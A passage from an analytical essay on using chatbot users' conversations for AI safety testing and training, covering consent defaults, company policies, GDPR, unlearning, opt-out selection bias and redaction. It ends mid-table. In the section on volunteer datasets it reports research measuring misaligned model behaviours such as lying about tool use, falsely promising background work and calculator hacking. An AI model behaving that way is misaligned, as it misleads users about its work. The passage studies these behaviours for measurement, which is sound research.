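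The developer should also try a less private source first. Deployment Simulation gave useful, though weaker, forecasts with WildChat, and simulated users were enough for the mathematics experiment. If invented or volunteered conversations rank two models in the same order as a small sample of private logs, it may not be worth using more private logs.

When a company needs its own logs, recent ones are probably best. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used conversations from long periods but later found signs that the latest ones would have given better forecasts. If so, the company can delete old conversation openings as new ones arrive. It can also take only a few conversations from each person. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from ten with the same amount of training data, and Peng and colleagues found that data from more users produced a better reward model.

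Training on real conversations should meet a stricter standard. Developers should name the failure they want to correct and explain why invented examples would not be enough. A reviewer or a written rule should determine the desired answer, because user approval is unreliable when safety is at stake. Approval and complaints can still help reviewers choose which conversations to examine. Developers should then measure safety separately from user satisfaction, including for small groups of users, because a higher satisfaction score may hide a decline in safety.

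By this standard, Ruth's conversation is more clearly useful for testing than for training. Once reviewers have seen how a practical request can hide suicidal thoughts, they can write a conversation with the same pattern about an invented nurse in another town, much as researchers already reuse jailbreak tactics found in logs. It is still unclear whether a model would learn as much from the invented conversation as from Ruth's, because none of these training experiments compared real and invented conversations on a safety outcome.

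## Getting permission: defaults, exceptions and withdrawal

A developer that still wants to use Ruth's own conversation, rather than an invented one modelled on it, needs either her permission or a legal ground for using it without her permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and have separate rules for business customers. Anthropic also reserves the right to train on some conversations from users who have opted out, citing safety.

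### Ways of asking

Under opt-in, a company trains on a conversation only if the user agreed first, while under opt-out, it trains unless the user objects. The two would give the same result if everyone acted on their preference, but many people never change their settings. Suppose 20 users in 100 are happy to share their chats and 80 are not, and only one in ten of either group opens the settings page. Opt-in then gives the company the chats of 2 people, while opt-out gives it the chats of 92, including 72 who would rather have kept them private.

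A company can also require everyone to answer the consent question before they continue using the product. If the form starts blank, neither answer has the advantage of being the default. If "yes" is already selected, people in a hurry will leave it selected, and the result is probably closer to opt-out.

Some people volunteer their conversations or share them for payment or other benefits. WildChat users, for example, got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing theirs. Members of Anthropic's Trusted Tester Program explicitly opt in to training. Opting in like this is the clearest permission a company can get, but the conversations come only from the kind of people who sign up.

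Business contracts usually have the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on what customers write in ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its programming interface unless the organisation opts in. If the glassworks had bought such a plan and Ruth had used it, OpenAI would not have trained on her conversation. But a work account could expose her conversation to her foreman, whom she has more reason to fear than a contractor on another continent. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic may link an account opened with an employer's email address to the employer's account, and the employer's administrator may then be able to read the conversations.

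### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to promise consumers that it would not train on their chats, with two exceptions. On August 28, 2025, it announced that it would start training on the chats of people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, including when they use its programming tool Claude Code. Its business, government and education plans kept their own terms.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lists safety as the first benefit of using real conversations, which would make the company's systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats. The conversations would also make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. One switch covers both uses, so users can't help improve the detectors without also helping to build a better commercial product.

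Existing users saw a pop-up window with a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print below it, a training switch already set to "On", according to Field in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler's description is better because anyone who pressed "Accept" without noticing the switch had agreed to training. However, Anthropic required everyone to make a selection before continuing, so it did not enrol people who never saw the window.

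Early reports gave September 28 as the deadline. Anthropic later moved it to October 8, according to the change log in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

Anthropic also extended storage from 30 days to five years for people who allow training, but only for chats and coding sessions they start or resume after the change. The two periods are not directly comparable. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the 30 days are the time Anthropic takes to erase a chat from its systems after the user deletes it. A chat that Ruth leaves in her history can stay much longer than that, whether or not she allows training.

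Anthropic says that the longer retention period helps it develop models and improve safety. This is doubtful for testing, since OpenAI's researchers found signs that the most recent conversations give the best forecasts. Studying rare harms is a better reason to keep chats longer. If a type of fraud appears five times a month, a company that stores chats for 30 days has about five examples at any moment, and one that stores them for five years has about 300. But the company could get the same 300 by keeping only the fraud cases for five years, so rarity doesn't justify keeping ordinary conversations such as Ruth's requests for recipes.

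### What the companies may use

The table compares the rules for consumer accounts at OpenAI and Anthropic, with business accounts in the last row.

| Kind of conversation | OpenAI: may it train? | Anthropic: may it train, and how long does it keep the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, training on | Yes | Yes; up to five years in de-identified form |
| Ordinary chat, training off | No, for chats after the opt-out | No, and future training also leaves out earlier chats |
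| Temporary or incognito chat | No | No |
| Chat that the user rated with a thumb | Yes, the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Yes, the whole conversation, even after an opt-out; five years |
| Chat flagged by safety systems | The training page lists no exception; staff may read the chat to investigate abuse | Yes, even after an opt-out; up to two years, and classifier scores up to seven |
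| Business account | Only if the organisation opts in | Separate commercial terms apply |

Ruth's timing therefore matters more at OpenAI. If she opts out the morning after her conversation, OpenAI promises only to leave her new conversations out of training, while Anthropic promises to leave her earlier ones out of future training as well.

The other large developers also train on chats by default. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) summarises a study in which Jennifer King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These included privacy policies, linked policies, and help pages reachable from the chat window. The team used a method based on California's privacy law to examine whether each company trains on chats, what personal data it collects for training, and what choice users have.

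All six developers trained on users' chats by default, and only some let users opt out. Some kept chats indefinitely, and only some said they removed personal information first. Some also let people read transcripts for training.

The study found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon routinely combine information from chats with data from their other products, such as searches, purchases and social media activity. This poses a different risk from training. A model trained on Ruth's chat may never mention Behçet's disease again, but an advertising profile that includes it could stay linked to her for years. King describes a hypothetical case in which a request for heart-friendly recipes leads to advertisements for medicines, and the information eventually reaches an insurer.

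The companies also differed in how they treated children. Google had announced that it would train on teenagers' data if they opted in. Microsoft said it collected data from under-18s but did not use it to build language models. Anthropic barred under-18s but did not verify ages at the time. Its July 2026 privacy policy provides for age checks in some circumstances. OpenAI now lets a parent decide whether it may train on conversations from a linked teenager's account.

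King's team could study only the companies' written policies, which can show that a company allows itself to train on chats, but not how many it uses or how well it removes names. King told ABC News (*AI chatbots and privacy*, 2026) that outsiders still don't know what data the companies remove before training. The team recommends opt-in consent for training, filtering of personal information by default, and a federal privacy law.

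### Training after the user has refused

Suppose Ruth uses Claude and has turned training off. Anthropic may still train on her conversation if its systems flag it for safety review. Under the terms in force since October 2025, Anthropic "will use Materials for model training" in this case and when a user sends feedback. ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of company policies, shows the same two exceptions in the privacy policy that took effect in July 2026.

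The exceptions are older than the training default, but the safety exception has grown. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) let the company use flagged chats to improve how it detects violations and enforces its policies, including by training models for its trust and safety team. The 2025 terms also allow it to use them to "advance our safety research" and no longer limit training to models for that team. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), a help page dated March 16, still gives the narrower description. The terms are the contract, so users should assume that the broader version applies. That version seems broad enough to cover training Claude itself.

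There is a good argument for some kind of exception to opt-outs for flagged conversations, because they include the attacks and abuses that a company most needs to learn from. Someone using a chatbot to plan a fraud has an obvious reason to opt out, so a detector trained only on conversations from willing users would have few such examples. If the detector keeps flagging novelists and nurses by mistake, the company also needs their conversations to train the detector to tell them apart from real abuse. The novelists and nurses would benefit because they would be flagged less often.

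The argument against exempting flagged conversations from a user's opt-out is that these are often the conversations people would least like to share. Ruth had turned off training before she told a chatbot that everyone would be better off without her, and she broke no rule by saying it.

Many flagged chats may also be harmless, even if the detector is good. Suppose that 100 conversations in 100,000 break the rules, and that the detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, or about 500. Of the 590 flagged conversations, 85% come from people who did nothing wrong, and all of them lose the protection of their opt-out. These figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever violations are rare.

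Users can at least avoid the feedback exception by not rating replies, if they know that rating even one shares the whole conversation.

Much of the argument for the safety exception supports only reading and keeping conversations. A company has to read a suspicious conversation to stop a fraud, and it may need to keep it for a while, but neither requires training on it. Training a classifier goes further, though a classifier can't repeat Ruth's words. Training the chatbot is the most useful for someone in her position, because it could teach the model to ask whether she is safe, but the model could also repeat what she wrote.

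An exception would be easiest to defend if it only allowed companies to train classifiers, and only on conversations that a reviewer had confirmed as violations. When someone in distress has refused permission, a company could have a reviewer write an invented conversation with the same pattern, as suggested in the previous section. The reviewer would still have read the original, so Ruth would lose some privacy. Nobody has published a comparison of how well a detector works with and without conversations from people who opted out, so it is hard to say how much a narrower exception would reduce safety.

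Some of Anthropic's business customers had contracts under which it stored none of their conversations. In *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company announced that from June 9, 2026 it would require 30 days' storage even from these customers if they used its most capable models. It explained that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets through, are visible only across many requests. Staff could open a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing, and a log that staff could not alter would record each access.

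Three months later, after working with more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a different arrangement. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes monitoring for misuse with the data stored in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by late November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Consumers do not have this option. The arrangement is for detecting misuse, not for training, but it suggests that a company can look for dangerous patterns without holding all the data itself, at least when customers are large enough to insist.

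### What European law requires

A developer needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to train on the personal data of users in the European Union. For conversation logs, the realistic options are consent and legitimate interest.

Consent must be a free, specific and informed act. The regulation rules out boxes ticked in advance, so a switch already set to "On" would be a weak basis for consent. Anthropic invokes legitimate interest, which doesn't require the user to agree. Wheeler quotes this interest as making sure that "artificial intelligence has a positive impact on society".

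In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, accepted that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model. The interest must be lawful and clearly stated, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest.

Ruth's case easily passes the first test, because preventing harmful replies to suicidal users is plainly a legitimate aim. The second is harder to pass, because her conversation isn't necessary if an invented one would teach the model as much. The lack of experiments comparing the two is therefore a legal problem as well as a scientific one. The third depends partly on what she could reasonably have expected when she wrote to a chatbot at two in the morning. Clear notice, de-identification and an easy way to object help the developer meet this test.

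People also have a right to object when a company uses their data on this ground. The company must then stop, unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. In Europe, Anthropic would probably have to justify its safety exception by this test. That seems feasible for a confirmed attempt to build a weapon, but much harder for Ruth's conversation.

Ruth's illness and her suicidal thoughts are health data, which have extra protection. Legitimate interest alone isn't enough to process them. A company also needs an exception, and for a commercial chatbot the obvious one is explicit consent. A developer can't easily exclude such chats, because people mention their health in the middle of emails, recipes and complaints about work. Ruth also can't consent on behalf of the foreman she describes. Anthropic's terms require users to promise that they have all the permissions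 needed for what they type, but this makes Ruth responsible without obtaining the foreman's consent.

The developer must also tell people what will happen to their data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this duty in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling them it would. The Court held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and that it depends on whether that organisation can identify them, regardless of whether the recipient can.

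Constantin applies this to OpenAI's contractors, arguing that OpenAI can't excuse a failure to tell users by pointing out that the contractors don't see usernames. The reasoning is sound, although the case concerned a parallel law for EU institutions, not a chatbot company, and it doesn't settle whether the help page OpenAI pointed to is enough notice. But the ruling also says that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone, which helps developers. A contractor who reads about a rare illness at Marrowby's only glassworks, however, may well have a realistic way of identifying the person.

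Italy's regulator fined OpenAI 15 million euros in December 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. According to Constantin, nine million euros of the fine was for processing data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI contested the decision, so it shows how one regulator read the law but is weaker evidence of what the law requires.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to confirm that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest. The change would also allow some health data to remain in a training set if the developer had tried to keep it out. In exchange, people would get an unconditional right to object. That would leave less room for a safety exception than the current rule, which lets a company refuse an objection if it can show compelling grounds.

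### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The strictest general state law, California's, applies to all six companies in the Stanford study. It gives people the right to see and delete their data, but it doesn't require a company to get an adult's agreement before training on a chat.

In January 2026, Anthropic added a policy for states that have separate laws on consumer health data. It covers users there who connect outside health apps to Claude. Ruth typed the name of her illness into an email, so the policy would not apply to her conversation.

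Federal regulators can still act against a company that breaks its own promises. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users and made it delete face recognition models built with their photos. A written promise not to train on someone's chats therefore has some legal force, which is one reason the exact wording of an exception matters.

### What withdrawal can undo

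Users who allowed training can later keep a chat out of future training by turning the setting off or deleting the chat. Anthropic can't remove the chat from a training run that has already begun, and the data remain in models it has already trained. Under European law, this is not in itself a breach, because withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful.

Finding the right record can be difficult too. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company removes the link between a chat and the user's ID before using the chat. This protects Ruth from people who work with the training set, but makes her chat harder to find when she wants it removed. To honour a deletion request, a company has to be able to match the training copy to the original, at least until it starts training. Anthropic warns that people's rights over its training data are limited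 and that acting on requests is complex.

The reliable way to remove Ruth's influence from a finished model is to train it again without her conversation. Chat logs mostly enter in the later stages of training, so the company can start from a copy of the model saved before those stages. But it then has to repeat those stages and everything that came afterwards, including the safety tests, and it won't do this each time a single user changes their mind. In practice, her conversation continues to influence the model until the company retires it. If the company has published the model's weights, other people can keep using it even after that, for as long as they like.

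Machine unlearning tries to get the same result more cheaply, by adjusting the finished model. If A(D) is the model that results from training on a dataset D, and x is Ruth's conversation, the aim is a procedure U for which

U(A(D), x) ≈ A(D without x)

The adjusted model should behave like one that never saw her conversation. A simple method reverses the usual training step. Training changes the model's parameters θ to lower its loss L on an example, and unlearning changes them to raise it:

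θ_new = θ + η ∇L(θ; x)

where ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the size of the step.

It is hard to know when to stop unlearning. In the earlier example, the model had a loss of 2.1 on Ruth's email, and a comparable model that had never seen it had a loss of 3.0. Unlearning should raise the loss to about 3.0. If the loss only reaches 2.5, the foreman can still tell that the email was in the training set. The foreman can also tell if it rises to 6.0, because the model is then strangely bad at predicting this one email. The company usually doesn't know the right target, because finding it would mean training the comparison model, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.

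Unlearning one text can also leave the model with the same facts from other texts. The answer a reviewer wrote for Ruth repeats the glassworks and the illness, and another training set may contain a summary of her conversation. Stronger unlearning to remove all of this can damage what the model learned from other people, including how to recognise someone in distress. Even if the model no longer gives her details when asked, further training may bring them back. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* found a similar effect with the Enron email addresses, although that experiment did not involve unlearning.

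A model can reproduce parts of what it trained on, even though, as Anthropic tells users, models "do not store text like a database". The European Data Protection Board concluded in its 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. The Board also said that regulators could order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase the data or even the model. For a user who simply changes her mind, the choice she makes before the next training run matters far more than anything she can request afterwards.

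## What opt-outs and volunteer datasets leave out

A user who turns training off before a conversation protects that conversation, and losing one conversation among billions barely changes what the company can learn about everyone else. But losing many can cause selection bias if the people who refuse differ from the people who agree, either in what they talk about or in how the model fails them.

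Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and 1% of them, or 10,000, concern self-harm. If users withhold 10% of the other conversations but 40% of these, the company is left with 891,000 conversations on other subjects and 6,000 about self-harm. Self-harm then makes up about 0.67% of the data, so it looks about a third less common than it is.

If users had instead withheld 40% of every kind of conversation, the company would have lost far more data, but self-harm would still make up 1% of it. The error depends on how many people refuse and on how different they are:

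error = r × (rate in shared conversations − rate in withheld ones)

Here r is the share of all conversations that users withhold, 10.3% in the example. Self-harm comes up in 0.67% of the shared conversations and 3.88% of the withheld ones, so estimating its overall rate from the shared conversations alone gives an error of −0.33 percentage points. An error of that size would hardly matter for a common subject such as cooking, but it is a third of the overall rate for self-harm, which is about 1%.

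### What reweighting can repair

The usual correction is to weight each remaining conversation by 1/(1 − refusal rate), using the refusal rate for its kind, so that it also represents the missing conversations of that kind. Each self-harm conversation then counts 1.67 times and each of the others 1.11 times. The 6,000 self-harm conversations again count as 10,000, the 891,000 others count as 990,000, and the self-harm share returns to 1%.

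To do this, the company has to know how often users withhold conversations on each subject. It may be able to find out, because opting out stops the company from training on conversations but not from storing them. A classifier could count the withheld conversations on each subject without anyone reading them, if the company's promises to those users allow it.

Williams and colleagues suggest a related technique for very rare failures, in which the developer oversamples the conversations most likely to go wrong, then corrects the estimate with weights. These weights are exact because the developer sets the sampling probabilities. When users can refuse to be included, the developer has to estimate those probabilities.

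Weighting shared conversations by subject can't correct for differences between people who talk about the same subject. Suppose users share 6,000 of 10,000 conversations about self-harm. The model gives a harmful reply in 2% of these and in 5% of the 4,000 withheld, perhaps because people who distrust the company only hint at their plans, and the model misses hints. That makes 120 harmful replies in the shared conversations and 200 in the withheld ones, so the true rate is 3.2%. The company finds the 120, scales them up to 200 in 10,000, and reports 2%, with no way to detect the error from the shared conversations alone.

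For training, missing variety matters more than a distorted share, because the developer chooses the mix of examples. Repeating the 6,000 shared conversations won't teach a classifier to recognise hints that appear only in the other 4,000.

### Who refuses

No large developer appears to have published the share of users who opt out of training, or compared those users' conversations with other people's. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google and Meta gave users no clear way to opt out. Their logs may therefore be missing few conversations because of opt-outs, but their users had less control over their data.

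In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 American adults who use chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant judged four of nine privacy controls and reported whether they had used them in such conversations. Among participants asked about each control, 14% had used the training opt-out and 46% had deleted a conversation. Deletion may therefore remove more of these conversations from future datasets than opting out does, and an opt-out rate alone would understate how much is missing.

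The training switch also confused people. Some didn't know whether training would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's, so leaving the switch on is weak evidence that a user is happy to share. About one participant in six thought that no control could really protect them. One of them shared only what they would be comfortable with everyone on the planet knowing. What such users hold back doesn't appear in logs or opt-out statistics.

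The survey relied on people's memories, left out those who avoid chatbots for emotional matters, and had no comparison group of ordinary conversations. The 14% figure therefore doesn't show whether people withhold sensitive conversations more often than ordinary ones.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a small study in which four students opted out of training and five kept the default, most of them without giving a reason. One of the five first meant to opt out but stayed in after reading a description consistent with ChatGPT's. The wording of a settings page can evidently affect whose conversations are in the data.

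Medical research has much better figures, though they are only an analogy, since sharing a hospital record with researchers is a different decision from letting a company train on a chat. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent to the reuse of health records. Only one study tried both defaults, asking Australian mothers whether researchers could link their children's vaccination and hospital records. It found that 21% consented under opt-in and 95.6% under opt-out. Other opt-in studies had much higher consent rates, averaging 84%, so opt-in doesn't always leave researchers with little data. How researchers ask probably matters a great deal.

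Under opt-in, the people who consented were more often male, better educated and better off. Patients of the NHS, England's public health service, can opt out of letting others use their records for purposes beyond their own care. *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) found that refusals were less common in the most deprived areas, so opt-out may instead lose slightly more of the better-off. A later study, *NHS national data opt-outs*, found no clear link with deprivation, which makes the opt-out pattern less certain than the opt-in one.

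Only 2.39% of NHS patients had opted out in this way by December 2017, but the rate varied by ethnicity and area. Among outpatients, it was 4.61% for black patients, 2.87% for white patients and 1.91% for Asian patients. Across local health areas, it ranged from 0.61% to 11.51%. At a few surgeries, more than 90% of patients were recorded as opting out, which Piel and colleagues considered very unlikely to reflect the patients' own requests. A chatbot company should check that its opt-out records match what users chose.

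Refusals can also rise suddenly. In June 2021, as the deadline approached for a planned central database of patient records, 1.3 million people in England opted out in about a month. The national opt-out rate rose from 2.77% to 4.97%, and it more than doubled among people in their forties. *NHS national data opt-outs* warns of "unpredictable distortion" in how often health events appear to occur.

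Something similar could happen to a chatbot company after a report that contractors read users' chats. If people in distress were the most likely to opt out, the measured rate of harmful replies would fall, and the company might credit its newest model for the drop. Williams and colleagues list privacy updates among the changes that can make past conversations a poor guide to future ones.

### Testing volunteers' conversations against private logs

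OpenAI's test of WildChat, the public collection of volunteers' conversations, comes closest to measuring what is lost by requiring consent. Williams and colleagues ran Deployment Simulation on 100,000 of these conversations from 2023 and 2024 to forecast how often GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would misbehave in real use.

The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. If the real rate were 10 cases per 100,000 replies, an average error would put the WildChat forecast at about 4 or 24, and the forecast from private logs at about 6 or 18. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts from WildChat are useful to an outside researcher who has nothing else, but a developer would be unwise to base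 a release decision on them alone.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to two older models, o3 and GPT-5. They singled out six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool use and promising to work in the background. The errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest, but they also report an average error of a factor of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six. The two figures can't be averages of the same kind, so it is safer to conclude only that the errors were larger for these six than to rely on the factor of 37.

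The poor results for tools make sense because WildChat contains little tool use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A failure like Ruth's, which develops over several messages, is unlikely to appear in such short conversations. But GPT-5.1 did show calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at roughly the real rate, so old conversations can still trigger a fault that appeared only in a newer model.

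Volunteers' conversations may work better for comparing models that differ more. Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of those models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models with invented conversations. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Private logs may therefore add little when comparing which company's model behaves better overall. But both rankings could mainly reflect general quality, in which case their agreement would be little evidence about rare and serious failures.

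Any of three differences between WildChat and the private logs could have caused the gap in error between 2.44 and 1.75. WildChat is two to three years older, comes from a free service on a website for machine learning developers, and contains only conversations from people who volunteered. The gap therefore does not measure how much accuracy a company would lose by asking for consent.

The private logs also contain only conversations from people who had left on the setting that allows their chats to be used for training, so the test compares people who opted in with people who did not opt out. It leaves out everyone who refused. If those people talk about self-harm more often, even the "real" rates are too low, and both forecasts could look accurate while sharing the same error.

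*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) helps separate the effect of age from the others. It compares WildChat conversations from before September 2024 with those of about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from the same year. The table shows some subjects that occasional users (active on ten days or fewer) discussed.

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
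| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The age of the data can't explain much of this. WildChat as a whole looked more like Copilot's most active users than its occasional ones. Many entries in the later part of the collection were identical templates for tasks such as translation, probably sent by programs. Some of the difference comes from the products, since Copilot was attached to a search engine and people used it mainly to look things up.

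It is unclear whether relying on volunteers makes the conversations in WildChat more or less sensitive than ordinary ones. Sheahan and Carroll expected people to keep sensitive matters out of conversations they had agreed to share. *Trust No Bot* (2024) points out that WildChat's setup might attract people with more sensitive or forbidden requests. This is plausible because *WildChat* (2024) reports that the service did not require an account. Someone who feared losing a ChatGPT account could try a forbidden request there instead.

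Anonymity also makes skew in the data harder to correct. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that nobody knows the ages or backgrounds of WildChat's users, so researchers can't weight them to match the public. Topics also differ between public collections. *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while WildChat had a cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. How researchers recruit users may matter as much as whether those users consented.

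A developer could measure how the consent default affects its data by randomly showing new users of one product either an opt-in or an opt-out screen, then comparing the subjects and failures in the two sets of logs a month later. The product, models and dates would be the same, so any clear difference would come from the consent screen. Both sets would still leave out people who would refuse under both defaults, but the developer would know what it loses by switching from one to the other.

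### Conversations that companies leave out

Companies also create gaps by excluding some kinds of conversations themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts left out temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, conversations with attachments, employees' conversations, use of its coding tool Codex, and traffic from apps that other companies build on its models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best describe the conversations that remain. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which reports what people use ChatGPT for, also leaves out Enterprise and Codex and states that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

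Temporary chats may be the most worrying exclusion for someone studying self-harm. In the survey by Kwesi and colleagues, people liked anonymous chats almost as much as deletion, and some liked them because they could vent without seeing the conversation again. One participant called the feature great for "temporary spirals". If many people use it this way, the developer is excluding some of the conversations in which a bad answer could do the most harm. But people choose temporary chats because the company promises not to train on them, and breaking that promise would give them a reason to say less.

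OpenAI left out attachments because its system couldn't process them, even though the users had allowed training. A patient who uploads a blood test and asks whether to stop a medicine may get a dangerous answer, and a text-only sample would miss it. OpenAI could include attachments without asking users for new permission, but it would have to find names and other identifiers in scans and photographs.

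Apps built on OpenAI's models are harder to cover. If Ruth had written to a companion app of this kind, the sample would not have included her conversation. A forecast for ChatGPT can't show how the same model behaves under another company's instructions.

### Asking for the missing conversations

A developer can also pay people to share their conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The participants obtained copies of their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them. Each received $5 for their conversations, $2 for a survey, and small amounts for files and other records. They donated 138,000 conversations in total, so the $5 payments came to about one cent per conversation.

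The donors had longer conversations than WildChat's heavy users, averaging 6.0 exchanges instead of 2.6. Health was the most common subject, at about 10%. WildChat's users knew from the start that they would be sharing their conversations, but most of the donors had presumably written theirs before they heard of the study, so they had no reason to write differently for researchers.

Paying people to donate their conversations still doesn't produce a representative sample. The study required at least 100 conversations over 90 days, which excluded occasional users. People can also delete conversations they want to hide before donating, or turn down the $5 and not donate at all. Of the donors, 61% were men, and only four of the 300 were 65 or older. Researchers can at least see these imbalances because the donors filled in a survey. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), another dataset from recruited participants,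 also records their age, gender, education, occupation and use of AI.

Researchers can use this information to reweight the donors, but only to a limited extent. If people over 65 made up 10% of a chatbot's users, each of the four older donors would have to count as about 7.5 people, and one unusual donor could change the result for the whole age group.

The number of donors also matters more than the number of conversations. The histories contain about 825,000 exchanges. A new model answering all of them would give unsafe help with self-harm about 30 times at the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 (3.7 per 100,000). But those 30 replies might involve only three or four people, and the developer would then learn how the model fails those people, not users in general.

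Complete histories are a greater privacy risk than scattered conversations, because years of small details can identify someone even without a name. Karnam and colleagues did not collect the file with donors' profile details. They keep the data on secure servers, do not share it with third parties, and will delete it within three years of the project's end. These limits protect the donors, but a developer would have to recruit its own donors.

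In targeted donation, a company asks users for only the kind of conversation that is missing. In the invented example, users withheld 4,000 conversations about self-harm. If the company asked those users to donate them and 5% agreed, it would receive 200. At the true failure rate of 5%, about 10 of these would contain a harmful reply, while the company would expect 4 from its weighted estimate of 2%. That difference would suggest that the estimate was too low, although the 200 donors might differ from the users who refused again.

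However, to find these people, the company would have to use a record that they may be suicidal, and an invitation could reach them at a terrible moment. It would be safer to invite a random sample of users who had opted out to donate a conversation in which the model responded badly. They could take their time rereading it and cut whatever they wanted to keep private. Because users would choose which conversations to donate, the company could not use the donations to estimate how often the model fails, but it could learn about kinds of failure it had not seen. Ruth might donate her last few messages and cut the email to her foreman. Reviewers would then see her distress and the bad reply, but not the ordinary request for a sick note that had made the distress easy to miss.

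## Redacting conversations and what redaction misses

Ruth could cut the email herself before donating her conversation, but a company preparing millions of logs has to find names and other identifiers automatically. Redaction software now finds most of them but leaves the rest of the story, which can still identify the writer. Removing more would protect people better but could also remove the details that show whether a message is a threat or a plea for help.

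### From raw log to redacted copy

The company first removes the user ID, email address and IP address stored alongside the text. It may replace them with a random code so that reviewers can still see which conversations come from the same person. Leaving out the code makes it much harder to piece together a user's history from the training set, but reviewers then can't see a danger that only earlier conversations reveal.

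In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) measured how much those earlier conversations matter. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, after a program on each donor's computer had removed names and email addresses. A language model rated the safety of ChatGPT's health answers twice, once with only the recent messages and once with a profile of what the donor had revealed earlier. The profile raised the share of conversations rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe without the profile were rated high-risk with it. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most.

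The comparison covers only the 5,657 health conversations for which the user had already revealed something relevant, and a model, not doctors, gave the ratings. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) had found the same effect with invented users. A model rated answers safe (5 out of 7) at first, but somewhat unsafe (3 out of 7) when given the circumstances of a highly vulnerable user. Neither result depends on anyone's name, so a company can study such failures without knowing who its users are, as long as it keeps a code or a short health profile.

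Next, software looks for identifiers in the text itself. Some, such as email addresses, have a fixed form, and a simple rule will find nearly all of them. *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open language model, describes using such rules on hundreds of terabytes of training text to replace email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. Names such as "Ruth" have no fixed form, so developers look for them with dictionaries or models trained on labelled text.

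A trained model can miss many names in unfamiliar text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites one that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. It is therefore safer to run several kinds of detector and remove whatever any of them finds. *VEILED-SH* (2026), which presents a dataset about indirect expressions of self-harm, describes running a name detector and then searching for leftover identifiers by exact text and by pattern.

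The company must then decide what to replace each identifier with. The table shows part of Ruth's conversation after four kinds of replacement, assuming the software finds every name, place, date and phone number.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
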